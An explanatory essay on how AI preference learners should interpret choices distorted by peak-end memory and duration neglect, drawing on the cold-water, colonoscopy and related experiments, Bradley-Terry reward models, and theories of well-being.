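# How AI systems that learn preferences should treat choices shaped by remembered peaks and endings

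## What a preference learner infers and how memory shapes its evidence

A preference learner is a system that infers what a person wants from their choices, comparisons or ratings, and then acts on the inference. Examples include a streaming service that picks the next film, a robot that learns from people's corrections how to carry a cup, and a chatbot trained on human judgments of its answers. Such systems treat choices as evidence of what is good for the chooser. But people mostly rely on memory to decide which experiences to repeat, and memory gives extra weight to an episode's most intense moment and its last one. A learner that doesn't correct for this may end up giving people mediocre experiences that they remember fondly. Whether that would be a mistake depends as much on what makes a life go well as on psychology or statistics.

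Suppose a woman is deciding which of two week-long holidays to repeat, and that she could have scored each day at the time, with 0 for neutral and 10 for the best possible. At the lake she had six days at 7 and a last day at 3, half of which she spent waiting for a delayed flight. On the coast it rained for five days (4 each), the sixth day was glorious (9), and the last ended with a long dinner by the harbour (8). The lake has the higher total, 45 to 37. But she remembers the lake partly for the airport and the coast for the sun and the dinner, so she books the coast.

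Real holidaymakers seem to choose roughly this way. In *What to Do on Spring Break?*, Wirtz, Kruger and colleagues (2003) gave 41 students handheld computers that prompted them seven times a day during their trips to record how they felt. The students also predicted their enjoyment beforehand and recalled it afterwards, and about five weeks after the break they said whether they would take the same trip again. Recorded and remembered enjoyment were closely correlated. Where they differed, remembered enjoyment predicted the wish to go back, and recorded enjoyment added nothing detectable to the prediction. The sample is small and nobody had to pay for a second trip, so the study supports the general point about memory better than it supports any exact formula.

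### Experience, memory and choice

*Back to Bentham?* (Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin, 1997) distinguishes experienced, remembered and decision utility. Experienced utility is how good or bad an episode feels moment by moment. Remembered utility is how good or bad the person later judges it to have been. Decision utility is the weight an outcome carries in the person's choices. Economists normally mean decision utility when they say "utility", and it is all that a choice reveals directly.

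Kahneman and colleagues use the example of a patient with profound amnesia who owns two toasters. One works normally and the other gives him an electric shock when he takes out the toast. By the next morning he has forgotten the shock, so he is indifferent between them. An observer who saw only his choices would conclude that the shock doesn't bother him. Ordinary memory fails less severely, but Kahneman and colleagues suspect that the rest of us are more like this patient than people like to think.

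According to the peak-end rule, the average of how people feel at an episode's most intense moment and at its end predicts its remembered utility well. In *Duration Neglect in Retrospective Evaluations of Affective Episodes*, Fredrickson and Kahneman (1993) had 32 students watch short film clips, some pleasant (penguins diving off a glacier) and some unpleasant (an amputation). The students moved a slider to report their feelings as they watched, then rated each clip as a whole. Every test clip had a short version and one roughly three times as long. Peak and end together correlated with the overall rating at .78 for pleasant clips and .69 for unpleasant ones. Once the researchers controlled for peak and end, clip length had almost no correlation with the rating (.06 and −.02). Longer unpleasant clips got somewhat worse ratings, but only because the bad feeling escalated as they went on.

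That near-zero correlation is an example of duration neglect, the finding that an episode's length has little effect on how people later judge it. The students noticed the difference in length, estimating on average that the long versions lasted twice as long as the short ones, but they gave it little weight.

Duration neglect violates temporal monotonicity, the principle that adding a painful moment makes an episode worse and adding a pleasant one makes it better. Most people accept this principle once they see it written down. In an earlier experiment that Fredrickson and Kahneman describe, people read series of discomfort ratings, taken every five minutes on a scale from 0 to 10, and judged how bad each episode had been overall. They reliably judged the series 2-5-8-4 less unpleasant than 2-5-8, though it is the same episode plus five more minutes of discomfort. The best-known demonstration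 with real pain is the cold-water experiment in *When More Pain is Preferred to Less* (1993), in which most people chose to repeat the longer of two painful trials.

### Two ways to score an episode

Write r₁, r₂, …, r_T for the values of an episode's moments. Then the two rules are:

Summed reward: S = r₁ + r₂ + … + r_T

Peak-end score: M = w × peak + (1 − w) × end

Here w is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much the peak counts relative to the end. Fredrickson and Kahneman weighted them equally, which makes w one half. *Decision-making with distorted memory* (2021) starts from the same kind of weighted average to examine how memory shapes later decisions. The table applies both rules and a plain average to the two holidays and the two discomfort series. For discomfort, a higher number is worse.

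| Episode | Moments | Sum | Plain average | Peak-end (w = ½) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lake holiday | 7, 7, 7, 7, 7, 7, 3 | 45 | 6.4 | 5 |
| Coast holiday | 4, 4, 4, 4, 4, 9, 8 | 37 | 5.3 | 8.5 |
| Shorter discomfort | 2, 5, 8 | 15 | 5 | 8 |
| Longer discomfort | 2, 5, 8, 4 | 19 | 4.75 | 6 |

The plain average is included because the evidence that people don't sum their moments is stronger than the evidence that they use only the peak and the end. *All's well that ends (and peaks) well?* (Alaybek, Dalal and colleagues, 2022) pooled 174 effect sizes and found that peak and end correlated with later evaluations at .581 (95% confidence interval .487 to .661), while duration had essentially no effect. But the average of all the moments did about as well as peak and end. An average ignores duration too, and it also makes 2-5-8-4 the milder episode. The difference between averaging and the peak-end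 formula matters for the holidays. Because they are the same length, someone who averaged would go back to the lake, as would someone who summed.

The peak-end rule also does not hold in every setting. *No Peak-End Rule for Simple Positive Experiences Observed in Children and Adults* (2019) reports three experiments with 988 people aged 2 to 97, which failed to replicate an earlier finding that a good gift followed by a lesser one pleases people less than the good gift alone. The effect does appear in everyday life. In *If you were happy and you know it, clap your hands!*, Scharbert, Utesch and colleagues (2025) followed 1,889 people and found that peaks and ends had a disproportionate influence on later judgments of well-being, though how much depended on the wording of the question. People may also need to recognize an ending as an ending for it to have this effect. Fredrickson found that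 strangers' feelings in their last conversation correlated with their judgment of the whole acquaintance only if they believed they would not talk again.

Kahneman and colleagues justify using the sum as the standard by deriving it from three axioms. First, adding a neutral stretch to an episode leaves its total value unchanged. Second, raising the value of a moment never lowers the total. Third, replacing one part of an episode with a better part improves the whole, whatever comes before or after. They prove that anyone who accepts all three must rank episodes by adding up momentary value over time (possibly after rescaling it), and that the order of the moments then makes no difference. The peak-end score violates the first axiom, because adding one neutral day to the end of the coast holiday would cut its score from 8.5 to 4.5.

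Someone who values good endings will object to the third axiom, which denies that a moment can matter more because of where it falls. Kahneman and colleagues reply that the measure of momentary feeling must already include such effects. For example, an afternoon with a book feels different after a morning of tennis than after a morning at a computer, and the afternoon's score should reflect that. *Back to Kahneman*, a response to their paper, argues that episodes meeting this kind of condition may be hard to find. The 1997 paper applies its axioms only where a separate value judgment has already established that experienced utility is what counts.

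### From choices to rewards

Preference learners use the same sum, mostly for engineering reasons. A typical one takes a trajectory, meaning a sequence of states and actions over time such as a robot's run or a conversation, and assigns each step a number, its reward. *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017) is the classic example. A person watches two short clips of behaviour and indicates which is better. The learner then looks for rewards that would make those answers likely, given a choice model, which is an assumption about how a person's reward gives rise to their choices. The usual choice model is logistic:

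P(person prefers 1 to 2) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(S₁ − S₂)))

S₁ and S₂ are the summed rewards of the two clips, and β sets how reliably the person picks the clip with the higher sum. Statisticians call this the Bradley-Terry model, and AI researchers often describe a person who chooses this way as "Boltzmann-rational". With β at 1, the person is equally likely to pick either clip if the sums are equal, and has a 73% chance of picking the higher one if it leads by one point and a 95% chance if it leads by three. The 2017 paper compares the model to Elo ratings in chess, where the difference between two players' ratings estimates the chance that one beats the other. To fit the model, the learner adjusts the rewards to make the observed choices as probable as possible. A second stage searches for behaviour that collects the most reward.

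Summing makes that second stage easy. Bewley and Lecue (2021) point out in *Interpretable Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Tree-Structured Reward Functions* that the learned objective then has the same structure as the one in ordinary reinforcement learning (training by trial and error to maximise a total reward), so any existing algorithm will work. But the formula holds only if a person comparing two clips behaves as if they had scored every step, given each step the same weight and added the scores correctly. Bewley and Lecue replace the logistic curve with one based on the normal distribution, but they still need this assumption because both curves start from a difference between sums.

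The assumption is still standard. *Reward Learning with Trees* (2022) calls it typical, *SP3O* (2026) attributes it to most of the literature on learning from human preferences, and *Reason-guided Human Reward Modeling for Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still combines step-by-step rewards and feeds them into a Bradley-Terry model. There are exceptions. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) found that the states in which clips start and end influence people's preferences independently of the sum, and proposed a model based on regret. *Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences* (2026) borrows from the peak-end rule to interpret the moments before a person corrects a robot.

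Suppose a learner assumes that people judge a trip by the sum of its daily scores, and it observes the woman booking the coast. If it had her daily scores, and β were 1, it would give that choice odds of about 1 in 3,000. It doesn't have them, so it infers rewards that give the coast the higher total. How it divides the credit among the days depends on the algorithm. Bewley and Lecue can't know in advance which steps earned a trajectory its standing, so they spread the credit evenly over all of them. If their procedure were applied to this choice alone, and no kind of day occurred on both trips, it would give a rainy day on the coast the same reward as the glorious one, and a higher reward than a fine day at the lake.

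If it sometimes rains on trips that end badly, more choices would fix some of this, but not all of it. A learner that was given each day's place in the week could learn a bonus for last days. But no reward attached to a single moment can represent a peak, because whether a moment is the peak depends on all the others. *If We Succeed* (Russell, 2022) gives a starker case of the same error, in which a machine watches someone blunder at chess, assumes the player is perfectly rational, and might well conclude that the player wanted to lose.

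### Two theories of what is good for her

Suppose instead that the learner correctly infers that the days at the lake added up to more and that she wants the coast anyway. Desire-satisfaction theory holds that a person's life goes well to the extent that their desires are fulfilled, meaning that things turn out as they wanted, whether or not they feel satisfied. On the simplest version, getting the coast is good for her because she wants it, and the daily scores matter only as far as she cares about them. But she may want the coast only as a means to an enjoyable week, in which case the lake would serve her underlying desire better. She presumably also wanted to be somewhere drier on each of the five wet days, and those desires have to be considered too.

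Informed-preference theory counts only what a person would want if she knew the relevant facts and made no errors of reasoning. To apply it to the holidays, we imagine her with the day-by-day record in front of her. Her preference for the coast counts if she would still choose it, but not if she would switch to the lake, because then it rested on a gap in the facts. It is harder to decide what counts as an error of reasoning. Forgetting the rain is a gap in the facts, but caring more about the last day than the third, with the rain fully in view, may just be a taste. A theory that classed every departure from the sum as an error would settle the dispute by definition. Some philosophers argue that both theories vindicate preferences for a good ending.

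### Three policies

An ending preference is a preference for one episode or life over another because it ends better, even if its moments are no better in total. A learner that detects one can honour it, treat it as a bias and correct for it, or defer to what the person endorses on reflection.

To honour it, the learner uses the peak-end score (or whatever rule fits the person best) both to interpret her choices and to plan for her, so it books the coast. If it could choose freely, it would look for one superb day and a good ending, and would have little reason to improve the rest of the week. The simplest desire-satisfaction theory supports this policy most directly.

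To correct for it, the learner still uses the peak-end score to interpret her choices, but it tries to recover how the days felt and plans for the highest sum, so it books the lake. Kahneman and colleagues motivate this correction by asking whether preferences that almost wholly neglect duration deserve respect. They do not endorse paternalism, however. They think the experiments weaken one argument for leaving people alone, that people generally know what is good for them, but not others, such as the value of freedom and the risk that those with coercive power will abuse it. The policy also depends heavily on the learner's model of her, and if she was expressing a taste, the correction overrides it.

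The standard design uses the sum in both places, so it implements neither policy. A system built this way can wrongly infer that she likes rain and then plan for more of it.

To defer, the learner asks her and acts on her reflective endorsement, meaning her approval of her own preference after considering how it arose and what she gives up by following it. Part of the rationale comes from Russell, who argues that machines should be uncertain about people's objectives and treat human behaviour as evidence of them, and that a machine built this way will generally defer to human control. He also notes that preferences change with experience, which leaves open which version of a person the machine should help. The woman might well give one answer in the rain and another at the harbour dinner, and her answer might also change within a single afternoon depending on how the learner asks. Kahneman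 and colleagues report that people who judge painful episodes one at a time mostly follow the peak-end rule, while people who choose between a long and a short episode laid out side by side almost always take the one with less pain.

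## The cold-water experiment: choosing the longer pain

People who have felt two pains often choose to repeat the longer one. Daniel Kahneman, Barbara Fredrickson, Charles Schreiber and Donald Redelmeier showed this with tubs of cold water in *When More Pain is Preferred to Less*. Their experiment is a good first case for a preference learner because one option contains all the pain of the other plus more. A learner that scores each option by adding up its moments can explain a choice of the longer pain only as noise or as a liking for the extra pain.

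The subjects were 32 male students at the University of California. Each did two trials, one with each hand. In the short trial, he held his hand in water at 14 °C for 60 seconds, which is moderately painful. In the long trial, he did the same for another 30 seconds after the first 60, while the experimenter secretly let the water warm to about 15 °C. The researchers varied which trial came first and which hand was used for each. They told the subjects that the study was about differences between the left and right hands, and gave no hint that the trials differed in any other way. During each trial, the subject used a dial to rate his discomfort from 0 to 14.

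All the subjects expected a third trial. After a seven-minute break, the experimenter asked each one which of the first two trials he wanted to repeat, and told him only later that there would be no third. So unlike the students in the spring-break study, these subjects thought they were about to go through the trial they chose.

Of the 32 subjects, 22 (69%) chose the long trial. None would have if they had been trying to minimise their pain. Average discomfort at 60 seconds was almost the same in both trials (8.44 and 8.34), and it fell by 2.65 points over the last half-minute of the long one. Subjects who felt this easing were much more likely to choose the long trial. Of the 21 whose discomfort fell by two points or more, 17 chose it, compared with 5 of the 11 who felt little or no improvement. Even those 21 were still in pain at the end of the long trial, when their discomfort averaged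 4.4.

The researchers then repeated the experiment without the dial, in case reporting discomfort second by second had drawn attention to the worst and last moments. Of 37 new subjects, 24 chose the long trial. That majority alone could be chance, but the two groups together make 46 out of 69, or two-thirds. Kahneman and colleagues also describe a version in which people heard ten seconds of unpleasant noise at 78 decibels, and the same ten seconds followed by four more at 66 decibels. They tended to prefer a repeat of the longer noise, and kept doing so over ten decisions. All of these episodes were short and had no pleasant moments, and the subjects just had to sit through them, so it is unclear how far the result extends to a holiday or a year at work.

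### What the subjects believed

After choosing, the cold-water subjects compared the two trials on scales from −5 to +5. On average, they rated the long trial as causing less discomfort overall and being easier to cope with. Both judgments were false, since the long trial contained everything in the short one plus another half-minute of pain. They judged duration more accurately. The group was right on average, though six subjects thought the long trial had been shorter and nine noticed no difference. After comparing the durations, one subject muttered, "The choice I made doesn't seem to make much sense."

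Subjects nearly always chose the trial they remembered as less uncomfortable. Choice correlated .80 with judged overall discomfort but only .16 with judged duration. Judged duration was also nearly unrelated to judged discomfort (.08). Most subjects knew which trial had lasted longer but did not use that knowledge.

Because the comparisons came after the choice, some of that .80 may reflect people justifying what they had just done. But a subject looking for a justification would also have had reason to call the long trial shorter, and most didn't. The false belief about discomfort is important for how a learner should treat the choice. Someone who picks the long trial because they think it hurt less wants less pain and is mistaken about which trial has less. Someone with a taste for gentle endings could make the same choice without that mistake.

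### Why the researchers called it a mistake

Kahneman, Fredrickson, Schreiber and Redelmeier argue that choosing the long trial was an error because they could find no good reason for it. No subject mentioned an advantage that made the extra pain worthwhile. The researchers also doubt that the people who chose the long trial would have kept a hand in the slowly warming water if someone had offered them a dry towel after 60 seconds at 14 °C. Nobody in the experiment got that offer, so this is a conjecture, but it has some indirect support. The researchers report that all the subjects pulled their hands out quickly as soon as they could.

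The same paper deals with several rival explanations. Interviews gave no sign that subjects wanted to show how much they could endure. Nobody described the last half-minute as pleasant. Subjects also weren't choosing the long trial for the relief of taking their hand out, because that relief was stronger after the short trial.

Subjects might instead have knowingly accepted an extra half minute of milder pain in exchange for a better memory, which a person could reasonably want. The researchers reject this explanation too. They argue that subjects relied on their memories to judge which trial was less bad, as people do in most choices, and that those memories were misleading. The subjects' false judgments of discomfort fit this account better, because someone who knowingly accepts more pain for a better memory has no need to believe that the longer trial involved less discomfort overall.

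Researchers also disagree about how often people make this kind of mistake. In *Joint Comment on "When Does Duration Matter in Judgment and Decision Making?"* (Ariely, Kahneman and Loewenstein, 2000), Kahneman and two of his critics agree that choosing the long trial doesn't by itself prove duration neglect, since someone who gave duration a little weight and the ending a lot would choose the same way. Ariely and Loewenstein think it is usually sensible to remember how bad an experience was without factoring in its length. People mostly know how long the next one will last, or can stop it when they like, so they can combine the remembered intensity with the new duration. Leaving duration out causes trouble only if they don't know how long the next experience will last, can't control it, and would find that it tends to last about as long as the previous one, a combination Ariely and Loewenstein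 believe is rare. Kahneman replies that people normally judge events one at a time, with nothing to draw their attention to duration, and so will often neglect it.

The cold-water experiment meets all three conditions, because the experimenter promised participants an exact repeat, controlled its length and never told them how long it would last. A preference learner can put its users in much the same position if it decides how long an episode lasts and doesn't tell them.

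### The same pattern with nothing to forget

A similar pattern appears when people can see a record of every moment, so bad memory can't fully explain it. In an experiment that Varey and Kahneman published in 1992, readers judged the discomfort series 2-5-8-4 less bad than 2-5-8, even though they had all the numbers on the page and were told to assume that the discomfort had no after-effects. Fredrickson and Kahneman report that the peak and the end together accounted for 94% of the variance in these readers' judgments, and that duration, which ranged from 15 to 35 minutes, accounted for only another 3%.

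The readers may have been expressing a value, that discomfort which eases off is better than discomfort which stops at its worst, even if it lasts five minutes longer. Or they may have made a mistake, averaging the numbers when they should have added them. Fredrickson and Kahneman argue for adding with the example of painful daily injections. If the difference between having seven and having nine is the pain of the eighth and ninth, then the suffering is a sum. That seems right for identical injections, but someone who cares about endings can agree and still deny that it settles how to judge a series whose last moment is milder than the rest.

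The best evidence on this question comes from Liersch and McKenzie (2009), in *Duration neglect by numbers*. They gave 113 students the same task, with nearly the same instructions. One group saw plain lists of numbers, as in the original, and duration made no significant difference to their ratings. A second group saw bar charts with a bar for each five minutes and empty space for the rest of a 50-minute maximum. Their ratings got significantly worse with each increase in length, from 15 to 25 to 35 minutes. A third group saw numbers in a grid that also showed the empty slots, and they neglected duration about as much as the first group, so the reminder of the maximum length doesn't explain the effect of the charts.

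If people held a considered view that easing off makes an episode better, that view should have persisted when they saw the episodes as charts, but it mostly didn't. The charts didn't lead people to add up each episode carefully, either. In a further experiment, Liersch and McKenzie cut off each chart where the episode ended, leaving no empty space, and much of the duration neglect came back. People seem to have been judging how full the frame was, which gives the same ranking as adding when the frame is a fixed size and the same ranking as averaging when the frame grows with the episode. Most said they had eyeballed their answers, whichever format they saw. The responses to the charts therefore agree with the sum, but they are poor evidence that people endorse it.

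Liersch and McKenzie also analyzed each person's answers separately. Among readers of the plain lists, a simple average of all the ratings best described 59% of people, and the average of peak and end best described only 19%. The two rules had fit the group's mean ratings almost equally well, with correlations of .87 and .84. Varey and Kahneman's readers may therefore have been averaging all the numbers without giving the ending extra weight. In that case, 2-5-8-4 is judged better than 2-5-8 because the added 4 lowers the average, and it would lower it just as much if it came first.

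A more charitable explanation is that readers may have taken "how bad the overall experience is" as a question about the typical level of discomfort. Ariely and colleagues agree that many conversational questions work this way. If a friend asks how painful a medical procedure was, one can properly describe the worst moment without mentioning how long the procedure lasted. If so, the readers made no error, because duration was irrelevant to the question they answered. But a learner that treated their ratings as preferences would wrongly infer that they didn't care how long the discomfort lasted.

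These findings count against treating the ratings as an expression of what people value. The strongest reason is that people almost always choose less pain when they compare the long and short profiles directly. For the same reason, the original judgments would probably have little authority under informed-preference theory. Direct comparison may lead people to add up the pain and overlook something they care about. But people who make the comparison have more of the relevant facts, and no one has shown that they regret their choices.

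### What a learner would infer

To see what a preference learner would infer from the cold-water choices, suppose discomfort is 8 for the first 60 seconds of either trial, then falls evenly to 5 over the last 30 seconds of the long one. These round numbers are close to the real averages. Discomfort averages 6.5 over the extra 30 seconds, which adds 195 to the total.

| Trial | Sum of discomfort | Plain average | Peak-end (w = ½) |
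|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 480 | 8 | 8 |
| Long | 675 | 7.5 | 6.5 |

Take first a learner that sees only the choices and assumes that people compare summed rewards. The opening 60 seconds are the same in both trials, so they cancel out, and the difference between the sums is just R, the total reward of the extra half-minute. The logistic choice model then becomes:

P(long) = 1 / (1 + e^(−βR))

To match the 22 of 32 people who chose the long trial, βR must equal the log-odds of that choice, ln(22/10), or about 0.79. Since β is positive, R must be too. With β at 1, the learner assigns the extra half-minute a reward of 0.79, or about 0.026 per second if it spreads the reward evenly. It therefore treats holding a hand in painfully cold, slowly warming water as good for people. If it then maximizes total reward and assumes that each additional second adds the same amount, it will keep the hand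 in the water for as long as it can.

This learner still fails when it is given the discomfort readings. If the reward of each second is minus the discomfort, the long trial comes out 195 points worse, so no positive β can make it the more likely choice. Even with β as low as 0.01, the model predicts that only 12% of people, or about 4 of the 32, will choose it. The learner fits the choices best by pushing β towards zero, which amounts to treating them as random.

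A learner with a peak-end choice model does not have this problem. The long trial scores 1.5 points better, so a β of about 0.53 reproduces the 22 in 32 subjects who chose it. Every second of cold water keeps its negative value, and the learner attributes the choice to the way people judge episodes. The model can also explain why the subjects differed. The 21 who felt a clear easing went from 8.5 at 60 seconds to 4.4 at the end, which gives the long trial an advantage of about 2 points if 8.5 was their peak. For the other 11, the two trials score about the same. With β at 0.7, the model predicts that 81% of the first group and half of the second will choose the long trial. The actual figures were 81% and 45%.

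The summing learner could match these figures too, by giving the extra half-minute a reward of 1.45 for the first group and −0.18 for the second. An engineer who checked only how well the model fitted the choices would see nothing wrong, and might even find the result plausible, since the model gives the higher reward to the group that hurt less in the last half-minute.

But a good fit is also weak evidence for the peak-end rule. Averaging gives the long trial an advantage of half a point, and with β at about 1.6 it fits the 22 in 32 equally well. The two rules can differ on whether adding a milder ending makes an experience better or worse. In Liersch and McKenzie's example, where higher numbers are worse, adding a 6 to the series 2-5-8 lowers the peak-end score from 8 to 7 but raises the average from 5 to 5.25. A learner that uses the wrong rule could add pain that the person would dislike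 even in retrospect.

Other features of an episode may belong in the choice model. In *Combining Experiences Over Time* (Ariely, 1998), 20 volunteers rated bursts of painful heat on the forearm, some constant and some rising or falling. Their ratings depended mainly on the final intensity and on the trend over the second half. Duration mattered when the heat changed, but little when it was constant. Across the studies they pooled, Alaybek and colleagues found a stronger effect for peak and end than for trend. The peak-end rule is therefore a fair starting point, but a learner has no reason to treat it as exact.

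It would help if the learner also had data showing that people withdraw their hands as soon as they can. This would be evidence that they dislike the water while they are in it, and a single reward for cold water would no longer fit both kinds of behaviour. The dry towel would be an even better test, because the person would choose whether to have the same half-minute just when they would have to feel it. Even then, the learner would need an assumption about which choice reflects what the person values, since choices alone don't generally distinguish values from errors.

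### Whether to add the milder pain

A learner that makes the right inference must still decide what to do for the person. If it minimizes the sum of discomfort, it ends the trial at 60 seconds, but if it minimizes the peak-end score, it adds the warming water. A further ten minutes at a discomfort of 5 would not change that score. A learner that minimized average discomfort would add those ten minutes too, because they would lower the average from 7.5 to about 5.3.

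The philosopher John Broome considers the same decision, with a surgeon in place of the learner, in *More pain or less?* (1996). He thinks it would be wrong to prolong the pain, even though the patient would judge the whole episode less bad. He argues that pain is bad in itself, whoever has it and wherever it comes in an episode, so there should be as little of it as possible. But he thinks enjoyment is valuable because it is nice for the person who has it, so we go by that person's own valuation. If she would rather a concert ended just after the best piece, we don't insist that she stay for pleasant but duller music.

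A learner that followed Broome would correct for ending preferences in painful episodes and honour them in pleasant ones. It would end the cold-water trial at 60 seconds, and it might well book the woman her week on the coast. This approach matches many people's intuitions, but it would need a way to handle episodes that mix pain and pleasure, as most holidays do. Broome doesn't think this asymmetry can be made fully coherent. He compares it to the common view that people have a duty not to create a child whose life would be full of pain, but no duty to create one who would be happy, and says the evidence is against anyone working that view out consistently.

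In *The choice between current and retrospective evaluations of pain* (2000), Beardman rejects Broome's explanation and doubts the intuition behind it. She offers other interpretations of the cold-water results, each introducing a different value that someone acting for the patient should consider. *Our choice between actual and remembered pain and our flawed preferences* (2000) agrees with her that the results need not show irrational preferences, and speculates that it makes biological sense to prefer pains with a certain peak and ending. In *Preferring more pain to less* (1999), Perrett argues that the experiments pose no serious ethical dilemma.

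The biological point does little to show that the preference is good for the person who has it. Kahneman and colleagues observe that natural selection favours fitness, which need not mean more pleasure or less pain over a lifetime. They cite experiments in which rats' fear depended on the strength of an electric shock but not on its duration. A memory that works like this may help an animal avoid danger and still be a poor guide to which of two pains to repeat.

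Beardman's position is harder to dismiss, because a person can value a gentle ending. But most of the cold-water subjects mistakenly said that the long trial had hurt less. The 1993 experiment didn't show subjects their own discomfort readings and then let them choose again. If they had still chosen the long trial, the case that they valued its gentler ending would be much stronger.

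## The colonoscopy trial: when the evidence is a rating made afterwards

The cold-water subjects showed their preferences by choosing what to go through next. Preference learners often get less information, perhaps a single score given after an episode ends. The best evidence on what such scores measure comes from patients having a colonoscopy, an examination of the bowel with a flexible camera. Donald Redelmeier and Daniel Kahneman first compared patients' ratings with their minute-by-minute pain. They and Joel Katz then added a milder ending to some procedures and tracked which patients returned for another colonoscopy.

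### What the ratings measured

For the first study, published in 1996, Redelmeier and Kahneman recruited 154 colonoscopy patients and 133 patients having lithotripsy, which breaks up kidney stones. According to a 2013 post on Reza Shadmehr's blog, the patients reported their pain every minute and then, an hour after the procedure, used the same scale to judge the total amount. The colonoscopies took anywhere from 4 minutes to more than an hour. (The post gives the longest as 67 minutes, and *When More Pain is Preferred to Less* gives it as 69.)

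*The problem with retrospective reports* (2011) recounts that patients did not remember longer procedures as more painful, but that remembered pain correlated .64 with pain at the worst moment and .44 with pain over the last three minutes. If patients had added up their pain, the seventeenfold range in procedure length should have had a large effect on their ratings.

Redelmeier and Kahneman explicitly asked patients for a total. Their patients therefore had less reason to rate the typical level of pain than readers who judge a list of discomfort scores, who may think that is the question. But the patients had to answer on an intensity scale that stopped at "extreme pain", and it is hard to see how anyone would express duration on it. A learner that reads "total pain: 6" as a sum would be taking the label more literally than the patients could.

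These correlations also can't show that a better ending improves the memory. Some patients may have had more sensitive bowels, and so felt more pain at the worst moment and at the end, and remembered more pain afterwards. Testing whether the ending itself matters required an experiment that changed it.

### Adding a milder ending

*Memories of colonoscopy* (2003), by Redelmeier, Katz and Kahneman, reports a trial with 682 outpatients in Ontario. Staff opened a sealed envelope only after the camera had reached its furthest point in the bowel. For about half the patients, the envelope contained an instruction to end the procedure by leaving the tip resting in the rectum for up to three minutes before removing it. This was uncomfortable but hurt less than having the camera moved around. The staff stayed in position and behaved as usual, and nobody told the patients which version they were getting.

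| Measure | Usual procedure | Added ending |
|---|---|---|
| Peak pain (0–10) | 8.1 | 8.0 |
| Pain over the last three minutes | 2.5 | 1.7 |
| Average pain | 3.7 | 3.5 |
| Length in minutes | 26.8 | 27.6 |
| Remembered total discomfort (0–10) | 4.9 | 4.4 |
| Rank among eight unpleasant experiences (8 = worst) | 4.6 | 4.1 |
| Patients ranking colonoscopy worst of the eight | 14.0% | 8.3% |
| Patients returning for another colonoscopy | 48% | 53% |

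Patients given the added ending remembered slightly less discomfort. Their ratings were half a point lower, or about a fifth of a standard deviation, and the published figures imply a 95% interval of roughly 0.1 to 0.9 points. Patients also ranked the procedure against experiences such as a visit to the dentist or two days in bed with flu, and these rankings shifted in the same direction.

The trial's measurements don't quite show that patients preferred more pain, though people usually describe it that way. If one minute at pain level 1 counts as one point, multiplying average pain by length gives about 99 points for the usual procedure and 97 for the extended one. This shortcut is reasonable because average pain and length were uncorrelated. An extra one to three minutes of low-level pain is hard to detect when the procedures' lengths had a standard deviation of about 15 minutes. We can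 still infer that the ending added pain, because the same patient would have felt less if the doctor had taken the camera out sooner.

The trial also offers evidence on whether people judge a past experience by its peak and end or by the average of its moments. Across patients, remembered discomfort correlated .56 with average pain, .44 with peak pain and .33 with pain over the last three minutes, which favours averaging. But the effect of the added ending looks more like the peak-end rule. Adding one to three minutes at a pain level of 1.7 would lower a 27-minute average of 3.7 by only 0.07 to 0.2, whereas lowering the end by 0.8 would take 0.4 off the average of peak and end. Remembered discomfort fell by 0.5. The confidence interval is too wide to rule out averaging, and the comparison assumes that patients rate a whole procedure on the same scale as its moments, but the ending does seem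 to have affected ratings beyond its contribution to the average. The procedure's length was barely correlated with remembered discomfort (.10 overall and .01 among patients who had no anaesthetic).

### Whether patients came back

The result for return visits, the trial's main outcome, is shaky. Over a median of 5.3 years, the odds of returning were 18% higher with the added ending, but the 95% interval ran from 13% lower to 59% higher, so the difference could easily be chance. Redelmeier and colleagues then adjusted for a previous colonoscopy, the reason for the procedure and abnormal findings, all of which strongly predicted who would return. The group with the added ending happened to have fewer patients with a previous colonoscopy, a follow-up examination or abnormal findings, so the adjustment increased the estimate to 41% (2% to 96%).

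The adjustment is sensible, but the researchers chose the three factors with a stepwise procedure, which keeps the factors that predict best, and the lower limit is barely above zero. Nearly all the benefit was among the 426 patients who had at most one of the three predictors. In that group, 43% returned after the added ending and 32% after the usual one. Among the other patients, the figures were 72% and 71%.

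Patients who remembered the procedure as worse were less likely to return. Among those who ranked it worst of the eight experiences, 45% returned, compared with 64% of those who ranked it best. This fits the idea that memory affects the decision, though people who dread medical procedures might both rank them badly and avoid them. The researchers also didn't know what each patient's doctor had advised, and some patients had no need to return.

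### Where the pattern weakens

Evidence for the peak-end rule extends beyond colonoscopies. Alaybek and colleagues found that peak and end predicted later evaluations better than an episode's beginning or its least intense moment did, and that the effect held across the conditions they examined. They also found that a plain average does about as well, but people may use both rules. In *Mental effort and discomfort*, a study of a demanding mental task, the average, the peak and the end each explained part of people's later ratings that the other two did not.

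Yen, Cheng and colleagues (2023) ran a similar trial with 266 women having a Pap test, the screening test for cervical cancer. In the modified version, the operator held the speculum still for another 15 seconds instead of removing it at once. *How to reduce pain recollection* (2023) reports that the women, who were behind a privacy curtain and unaware of the extra step, recalled less pain because of it. WhichTrial lists a larger trial, recruiting since March 2026, that will test whether the modified version gets more women to take part in screening. We should learn more about return visits from it than we could from the colonoscopy trial, but it isn't expected to finish until the end of 2030.

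In *All's Bad That Ends Bad* (2019), Müller, Witteman and colleagues also found a peak-end bias in memories of fear. They showed 64 women a clip from a horror film, which stopped at the most frightening moment for half of them and continued to a moderately frightening ending for the rest.

A Swedish trial did not find the effect. In *Effect of the trajectory of exertional breathlessness on symptom recall and anticipation* (2020), Elmberg, Ekström and colleagues studied 92 patients doing an exercise test on a stationary bicycle. Half stopped at their limit, and the others pedalled for two more minutes at about half their peak load. The easier ending reduced breathlessness in the final moments by about one point on a ten-point scale, but half an hour later the groups remembered nearly the same breathlessness (a difference of 0.22, with an interval from −0.45 to 0.90). Among the patients who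 had the easier ending, peak breathlessness predicted what they recalled, and final breathlessness did not improve the prediction.

This is a failure, but it does not clearly contradict the colonoscopy trial, because the trial's half-point effect lies well inside that interval. Both groups also had about ten minutes of recovery after the exercise, so patients who stopped at their worst may still have remembered their breathlessness easing.

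The effect also seems to depend on time and intensity. *End-of-visit experience and patient trust in traditional Chinese medicine outpatient care* cites evidence that peaks and ends predict ratings well at first but less well after somewhere between three and seven weeks, when people draw more on what they know about such events in general. It also cites a study of ordinary days in three national samples, in which the average feeling weighted by duration best predicted people's ratings and endings had little influence. Changing the wording of the question can also weaken the effect.

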